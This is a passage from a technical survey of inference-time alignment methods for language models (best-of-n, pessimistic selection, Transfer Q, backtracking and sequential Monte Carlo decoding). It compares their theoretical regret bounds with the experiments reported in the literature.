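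Because the theorem bounds a sum, it covers a decoder that picks one of the K value functions at random for each response. That decoder's expected regret is at most the average, which falls like 1/√K in general and like 1/K if the completions of each partial text all earn the same reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the last decoder is good.

The constants are enormous. With β = 0.1, 100 tokens, CV = 1, b = 10 and a vocabulary of 128,000, an average regret of 0.1 requires about 1.6 quadrillion rounds, even ignoring the hidden constant. In practice, Zhou's group skipped the random token and used two rounds. The second round raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

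For pass/fail rewards, a corollary replaces E with the largest value of 1/p, which would remove the exponential dependence on 1/β. But p = 0 for a finished wrong answer, so the corollary's bound is infinite on any problem the base model can get wrong. The general theorem still applies to those problems, with E equal to e^{1/β}, or 22,026 at β = 0.1.

Q♯ also takes the reward as given, so a reward model's mistakes carry over.

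### Errors on the texts that selection favors

Collecting data from the decoder deals with mismatch for value functions, where new labels are easy to get. Reward models, however, are usually trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues prove that realizability isn't enough in that case. In their example, which has four possible responses and a linear reward function, always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. This kind of failure can arise when a response appears in only one comparison and wins by luck, because it can then get a very high score no matter how many comparisons the other responses appear in.

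Their solution is a pessimistic method, which considers every reward function reasonably consistent with the data and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. On the same problem, its regret falls like 1/√m. The general theorem still requires coverage, measured in the reward function's features instead of in probabilities. A response that nobody compared can count as covered if its features are a combination of those in the data. This requirement is weaker than probability coverage, but it depends entirely on the reward being linear in those features.

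*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* concludes that the fitted reward needs no pessimistic correction. This doesn't contradict the case for pessimism, because the paper measures regret against a different target, the tilted distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1, tilting makes no response more than e^{1/β} times as likely as under the base model, so the KL penalty provides the coverage that Zhu's decoder lacks. Regret falls like 1/m, which is faster than 1/√m, but the bound contains a factor of (6/β)·e^{2/β+1}, which is about 120 at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1.

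In the theory of best-of-n, mismatch can raise the reward model's error on the selected responses to √n·ε. Since ε² shrinks like 1/m, where m is the number of comparisons, keeping the same guarantee while doubling n takes twice as many comparisons.

Averaging over prompts hides errors in the same way. Training controls the average error across many prompts, but Huang's theorems depend on the error for the individual prompt. The overall ε can be 0.01 even if ε is 0.1 on one prompt in every hundred.

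### What a practitioner can check

Tests can show that realizability fails, but they can't prove that it holds. If error on held-out data keeps falling as the training data grow, the main problem is finite data. If the error levels off and a larger network does better, the smaller network's class probably didn't contain the true function. If training the same network longer or with better tuning lowers even the training error, the problem was optimization. Some error always remains because outcomes are random. To estimate how much, a developer can have several people judge the same pair, or sample many completions of the same partial text.

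The Bradley–Terry model can also be tested. Among held-out pairs where the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of winning, that response should win about 80% of the time. Passing this test doesn't rule out cycles, so it helps to collect repeated judgments on all three pairs within some sets of three responses. About 300 judgments per pair are enough to estimate each win rate to within 5 or 6 percentage points.

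Value functions allow the most direct check. The developer takes partial texts written by the guided decoder, samples 1,000 base-model completions of each, and compares their average reward with the value function's prediction. The typical sampling error is 1.6 percentage points for a success rate of 50%. For a success rate of 0.1%, the error is as large as the rate itself, so the check is weakest for rare successes, which matter most when β is small. The effective sample size doesn't reliably reveal this problem. At β = 0.1, 100 completions have an effective sample size of 1 if one succeeds, which does reveal it, but 100, the highest possible value, if none succeed.

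Coverage can be measured when answers are either right or wrong, because the coverage coefficient is one divided by the base model's success rate. If 1,000 samples contain no right answer, the success rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the coefficient is above 330. Essays and conversation have no comparator to measure coverage against.

The most useful labels for best-of-n are on the responses it selects. In the first section's example, 50 labeled base-model samples usually include no bad responses, but nearly half of the responses selected at n = 64 are bad, so labeling a few of them reveals the problem. Rarer mistakes call for testing at a much larger n than the developer plans to use. If one in 10,000 base-model samples is worthless and the reward model ranks those samples highest, labeling 50 selected responses at n = 64 turns up a worthless one only 27% of the time, while labeling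 five at n = 10,000 does so 99% of the time.

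## What experiments show beside the bounds

With enough labeled responses, a researcher can measure how true quality changes as n grows or as a value function gets worse, and test whether the change matches the theorems' predictions. Most such experiments use mathematics problems because a program can easily check the final answers.

### The rise and fall of best-of-n

The classic curve comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the true reward. It labeled pairs of responses, they trained smaller reward models on those labels, and the smaller models then selected responses for best-of-n. A simple formula fitted the resulting gain in "true" reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model,

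$$\text{gain}=a\,d-b\,d^2,$$

where a and b depend on the smaller reward model.

The first term has the shape of the square-root ceiling on reward, and the second is the loss from overoptimization. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the divergence of the peak. This decline is slow because the divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1. If the formula can be extrapolated that far, a decoder whose true reward peaks at n = 100 would fall back to the base model's level at about 5 million samples. In Huang's bound, the loss from the reward model's errors is √n·ε, which grows much faster than the loss in the fitted formula. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, the former becomes 10 times as large and the latter 2.3 times. The bound has the right shape, a rise and then a fall, but the fall in this experiment was far gentler than the worst case.

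Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with real correctness labels. They drew about 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from this pool to simulate best-of-n for n up to 8,192. The tasks were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and 512 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They selected responses using four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. With the smallest, OASST, accuracy on GSM8K first rose with n and then fell, while the average score kept rising. With a well-tuned β, InferenceTimePessimism, the rule with the χ² penalty, avoided this drop in accuracy, and its average score stopped rising beyond a certain n.

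The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the base model for two of the base models. Best-of-n used n = 8,192, and InferenceTimePessimism had the same budget.

| Base model and task | Rule | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | Best-of-n | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| | InferenceTimePessimism | +0.9% | +5.6% | +12.0% | +12.4% |
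| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Best-of-n | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| | InferenceTimePessimism | +4.2% | +25.4% | +57.3% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | Best-of-n | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |
| | InferenceTimePessimism | +10.3% | +46.2% | +129.6% | +91.4% |

These are not percentage points. A base model that solves 80% of problems and loses 5.6% of its accuracy ends at 75.5%.

On MATH, best-of-n reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy by a fifth with one reward model and more than doubled it with another. The base model and its coverage of correct answers were the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the reward model.

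The paper reports 44 combinations of base model, task and reward model. With the two smaller reward models, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher accuracy in 20 of 22 cases. With the two larger ones, best-of-n did in 14 of 22. This is the direction the theory predicts, since caution should pay when the reward model's errors are large. But most of the differences are small. Only six exceed twice their combined standard error. Five of those favor pessimism, all with OASST, and the sixth is the large win for best-of-n with Mistral-7B and ArmoRM on GSM8K. (Both rules ran on the same prompts, so a paired comparison might separate more of them.)

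The comparison is also somewhat unfair to best-of-n. Huang's group picked the best β for pessimism but kept n at 8,192. A developer who could tune β could also tune n, and even n = 1 would have avoided every loss in the table. This fits Sriraman and Block's observation that well-tuned best-of-n mostly performed better in these experiments.

### Why the two rules so often tied

Huang and colleagues suspect that the near-ties are due to the tasks. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the two coverage coefficients coincide, so best-of-n already has a nearly optimal guarantee. They expect a larger gap with finer grading, such as also checking whether the proof is correct.

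This explains less than it seems to, because the guarantee is for a well-chosen n, about C·log(1/ε). If the base model solves a problem half the time, C is 2, and with ε = 0.05 the recommended n is about 6. The comparison used n = 8,192, which makes the error term √n·ε about 4.5, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A figure in the paper's appendix offers a better explanation. It plots the four reward models' scores for Gemma-2-2B's answers to one GSM8K problem, separating right answers from wrong ones. ArmoRM scored at least one right answer above every wrong one, so with enough draws, best-of-n would always return a right answer to that problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may be too cautious in such cases.

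The experiments also included open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, for which GPT-4o-mini judged each response against one from the base model. This could have shown whether the ties disappear when answers are not simply right or wrong. But with 128 prompts and 5 repetitions instead of 50, the results were too noisy to separate the two rules.

### Sizes and turning points

A small example shows that the bound can have a turning point when the actual failure rate has none. Suppose the base model is right half the time. The reward model scores 99% of responses correctly, as 0 or 1, and gives 0.5 to the other 1%, half of which are right. Then ε is 0.05. The simplified bound for worst-case coverage, $e^{-n/2}+0.05\sqrt n$, is smallest near n = 8, where it equals 0.16, and it passes 1 at n = 400. The actual failure rate is about 0.4% at n = 8 and keeps falling toward zero as n grows, because a response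 scored 0.5 never outranks a correct one scored 1.

At n = 8,192, the bound is uninformative for any ε above 0.011, and a reward model would have to be extremely accurate to have an ε that low. Yet best-of-n still performed well above the base model at this n with three of the four reward models in the table.

Many reward models produce scores on an arbitrary scale, so to measure ε, one has to choose how to rescale them before subtracting a true reward of 0 or 1. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so its theorem holds for whichever order-preserving rescaling gives the smallest ε. For InferenceTimePessimism, ε has to be measured on the scores that the decoder uses.

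Huang's group had 20,000 labeled responses per prompt, enough to estimate both C and ε on most prompts, but the paper does not present either number alongside the bound. Its experiments therefore support the predicted shape of the curve but do not test the formula.

With some imperfect scorers, accuracy levels off instead of falling as the number of attempts grows. In *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied coding problems in which a model keeps trying until a solution passes a set of unit tests. The tests were incomplete, so some wrong solutions passed. If 10% of a model's attempts on a problem are right and another 2% are wrong but pass, then 83% of accepted solutions are right, and more attempts cannot raise this. Weaker models had more false passes, so extra sampling could not always make them match a stronger model's single attempt. This plateau agrees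 with the theory of pass/fail checkers.

When submitting a wrong solution was worse than submitting none, the best number of attempts could be below ten. The model solves the easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a wrong solution may well pass the check before a right one does. Theorems about a single prompt do not describe this effect, because it depends on the mix of problems.

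### Adjusting caution to the prompt

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails, which sets its degree of caution for each prompt from the reward scores. They used the same three benchmarks and four reward models as Huang's group, with three of the same base models and n up to 1,024. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n again tended to lose accuracy at large n while their reward scores kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism tended to stop improving early. Best-of-Tails beat all the other methods for Mistral-7B with Gemma-RM on MATH. It roughly matched best-of-n for Llama-3-3B with Llama-RM on MMLU, and it behaved like InferenceTimePessimism for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-RM on GSM8K.

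The early stop may be partly due to how Hsu's group defined the cautious rule. Their formula omits the cutoff that Huang's algorithm computes, so low-scoring responses keep much of their weight, as they do at the cautious end of Best-of-Tails. If the experiments used the formula as written, they tested a weaker rule than the one in Huang's theorem.

The paper also measures the shape of the score distribution on individual prompts, which most experiments leave out. It estimates the tail index from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday requests, and the estimated tails ranged from very light to heavy. This supports the idea that one fixed setting will not suit every prompt. But the regret bounds depend on the tails of the errors, and this experiment measured the tails of the scores. So did Kwa's group, which found mostly light tails in two reward models.

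On AlpacaFarm, the "true reward" was itself a reward model fine-tuned on human preferences. All the rules again improved at first, and only best-of-n and its soft version later declined. Because the experiment used one learned score to select answers and another to evaluate them, it cannot reveal a mistake that both share, such as overrating long answers.

### Token-by-token guidance

Chakraborty and colleagues compared Transfer Q with other decoders in six setups, using base models of about 7 billion parameters and counterparts fine-tuned with DPO (direct preference optimization, a common method of training on comparisons). Transfer Q, which guides the fine-tuned model with scores of that model's own completions, had the highest average reward in every setup, ahead of the fine-tuned model alone, ARGS and a version of Controlled Decoding. Its average reward was up to 1.45 times that of Controlled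 Decoding, but this ratio depends on where zero is set, and rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero.

Chakraborty's group compared Transfer Q with an approximation of Controlled Decoding. The published method trains a prefix scorer, but the group did not have the method's code and left the scorer out. The result therefore doesn't show how Transfer Q compares with the published method.

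The experiment reports average reward under the given reward model, which is also the quantity in the Transfer Q theorem. But the theorem bounds how far that average falls below the best possible one, which nobody knows for real text, while the experiment shows how far it exceeds the averages of other decoders. The opening figure of the *Transfer Q* paper comes closest to the theorem's comparison. It uses best-of-n as a stand-in for the optimum, and Transfer Q's gap to it is smaller than Controlled Decoding's.

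If this stand-in uses one completion for each of ten candidate tokens at every position, a 500-token response requires generating as many tokens as about 2,500 complete responses. The natural comparison at equal compute would be best-of-2,500, but no theorem establishes which method would get the higher reward.

In the paper, GPT-4 also scored pairs of responses from 1 to 10 on 300 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which Transfer Q won or tied in the three setups tested this way.

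| Opponent | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS with the base model | 86.7% | 72.0% | 75.3% |
| ARGS with the fine-tuned model | 68.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 70.7% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| Approximate Controlled Decoding | 66.7% | 65.3% | 67.3% |

Counting ties as wins inflates these numbers. If two decoders were equally good and got equal marks on 35% of prompts, each would "win or tie" 67.5% of the time. The last row could therefore mean a clear advantage or none, depending on how often GPT-4 gave equal marks. The win-rate theorems count a tie as half a win, so equally good decoders always score 50%. GPT-4's marks also differ from the reward in the theorem, although good results on both are more reassuring than on just one.

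The theorem's main assumption is that the aligned model has exactly the tilted distribution for the target reward. In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues broke this assumption by altering a reward model, for example by making its last layer sparse, so that the available fine-tuned model no longer fitted the target. The decoder that ignored the mismatch did poorly, so the assumption evidently matters. The decoder that corrected for the mismatch by reweighting had the highest average reward, although it has no theoretical bound.

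### Backtracking

The theorems for VGB, the decoder that sometimes erases a token, bound how far its output distribution can be from the target distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore measured both how well the output matched the target and how often it passed a check.

Their simplest test reused the earlier task with the letters a, b and c, but a small network learned the values from sampled completions, with no error planted by hand. VGB's output had a lower KL divergence from the target than the output of token-by-token guidance, and its advantage grew with the length of the text. Ordinary training errors therefore accumulated as the planted error had. In the parity task, which the group designed so that the learned values lag behind the text, VGB found a passing text faster, and its advantage again grew with length.

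The group next trained a language model on strings of balanced brackets (a Dyck grammar), where [()] is valid but ([)] is not. Square brackets made up 80% of the training data, so the model was much less accurate at completing strings that began with many round ones. The group fixed a prefix of 16 round brackets and trained a value function on 10,000 completions. They compared VGB with blockwise best-of-n and blockwise rejection sampling, using blocks of 1 to 16 tokens and 2 to 32 candidates per block. Neither of the other methods beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity at any setting. At 32 candidates, they used about as many queries to the base model as VGB did.

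On 12 other unusual prefixes, VGB matched the target distribution better than token-by-token guidance, except early in the value function's training. The experiment measured this match with a proxy for distributional error, because the true error is infeasible to estimate over so many possible texts. VGB also needed fewer queries than rejection sampling on whole texts.

VGB's advantage was smaller in the most realistic test, in which a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Each decoder produced 1,000 valid test cases for each of 20 random seeds. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for token-by-token guidance, a gap of about twice the combined standard error. The two were statistically indistinguishable in the mix of data types and in the share of distinct outputs (37.4% and 37.0%). Rohatgi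 and colleagues suggest that some lengths are harder to generate than others, which would bias a decoder that cannot backtrack.

These results go in the direction the theory predicts, but they don't test the guarantee itself, because the tested version stopped after finishing its first text. According to the paper, the benefits also mostly required more computation.

### A test of a theorem's inputs

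Golowich and colleagues measured the quantities that their theorem for sequential Monte Carlo depends on and checked whether these predict the error, which the other experiments do not do.

The exact value function is unknown in real tasks, so one experiment uses a task where it can be computed. The base model is a language model with one prompt, and the target is the same model with a different prompt. If the reward of a finished text is its probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first, the tilted distribution is exactly the model's output distribution under the second prompt. The exact value of a partial text is then the same ratio for that partial text, which can be computed directly from the model's probabilities.

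This let them vary one input at a time. First they used exact values and many pairs of prompts, so that only the token-level coverage varied, and the sampling error correlated strongly with it. Then they gave the base model and the target the same prompt, which makes coverage perfect, and varied the accuracy of the value function. The sampling error correlated strongly with that accuracy too. Both results support the theorem's choice of inputs.

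The experiments match the theory in ordering but not in size. They used KL divergences to measure both inputs, because the χ² divergence in the theorem would have taken far too many samples to estimate. The bound is also too large to be useful at practical scale. With 32 particles, it falls below 1 only for texts of at most five steps, even with an exact value function and perfect coverage.

The next table sorts the main experiments by how they relate to the theory.

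| Experiment | What the theorem bounds | What the experiment measured | What the theory got right | What it left loose or open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, Huang and colleagues | Shortfall in true reward from a comparator | Accuracy relative to the base model | Rise and fall with a weak reward model; caution helps most there | Size of the loss; the n at which accuracy turns |
| Best-of-Tails, Hsu and colleagues | Shortfall in true reward from the best policy | Accuracy, or another reward model's score | Gains from adapting to the prompt | Whether the tails of the scores reflect the tails of the errors |
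| Transfer Q, Chakraborty and colleagues | Shortfall in the given reward from the best policy | The given reward and GPT-4's marks, against other decoders | A mismatch between aligned model and target reward does harm | Size of the shortfall; comparison at equal cost |
| VGB, Rohatgi and colleagues | Distance from the target distribution | KL divergence, accuracy, diversity and histograms | Backtracking helps more as texts get longer | Effect of stopping at the first finished text |
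| Prompt switching, Golowich and colleagues | Distance from the target distribution | Sampling error | Coverage and value error predict it | Number of particles needed |

### When a worse value function gives better answers

Golowich and colleagues then ran sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles and best-of-32 a hundred times each on every problem in Math500, a mathematics benchmark. Sequential Monte Carlo was more accurate on most problems, so its advantage did not come from a few lucky cases. Earlier studies had shown an advantage only on average.

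Here the group estimated the χ² divergence between the target's partial solutions and those that the learned value function favors. A larger divergence means a worse value function and a weaker guarantee from the theorem, but it often went with higher accuracy. The group could not explain this and left it as an open question.

Part of the answer may be that the theorem bounds the decoder's distance from a target distribution rather than its accuracy. The target is the base model restricted to correct solutions, in their original proportions. A decoder within a distance δ of this target is correct at least 1 − δ of the time, but a decoder far from it can also be correct every time. For example, the decoder with the slight preference for the letter a drifts far from its target, although all its texts pass the check. Similarly, a value function may overrate one familiar method of solving a problem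 and underrate other valid ones. The decoder would then sample correct solutions in the wrong proportions, but quite possibly produce more correct answers.

If this is the reason, a theorem about accuracy would need an error measure that counts only confusing right solutions with wrong ones and ignores the proportions among right solutions. When answers are either right or wrong, the pairwise error in the win-rate theory would do this if it excluded pairs with tied true rewards.

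Value-guided search has even less theoretical support. Wang and colleagues found that it made better use of additional samples on competition mathematics than majority voting or best-of-n over complete solutions. It ends with a score-weighted vote, which helps when correct solutions agree on an answer and wrong ones give different answers. Coverage, reward-model error and value-function error don't measure whether wrong solutions agree with one another, so the vote could help on one problem and hurt on another even if all three values are the same for both.
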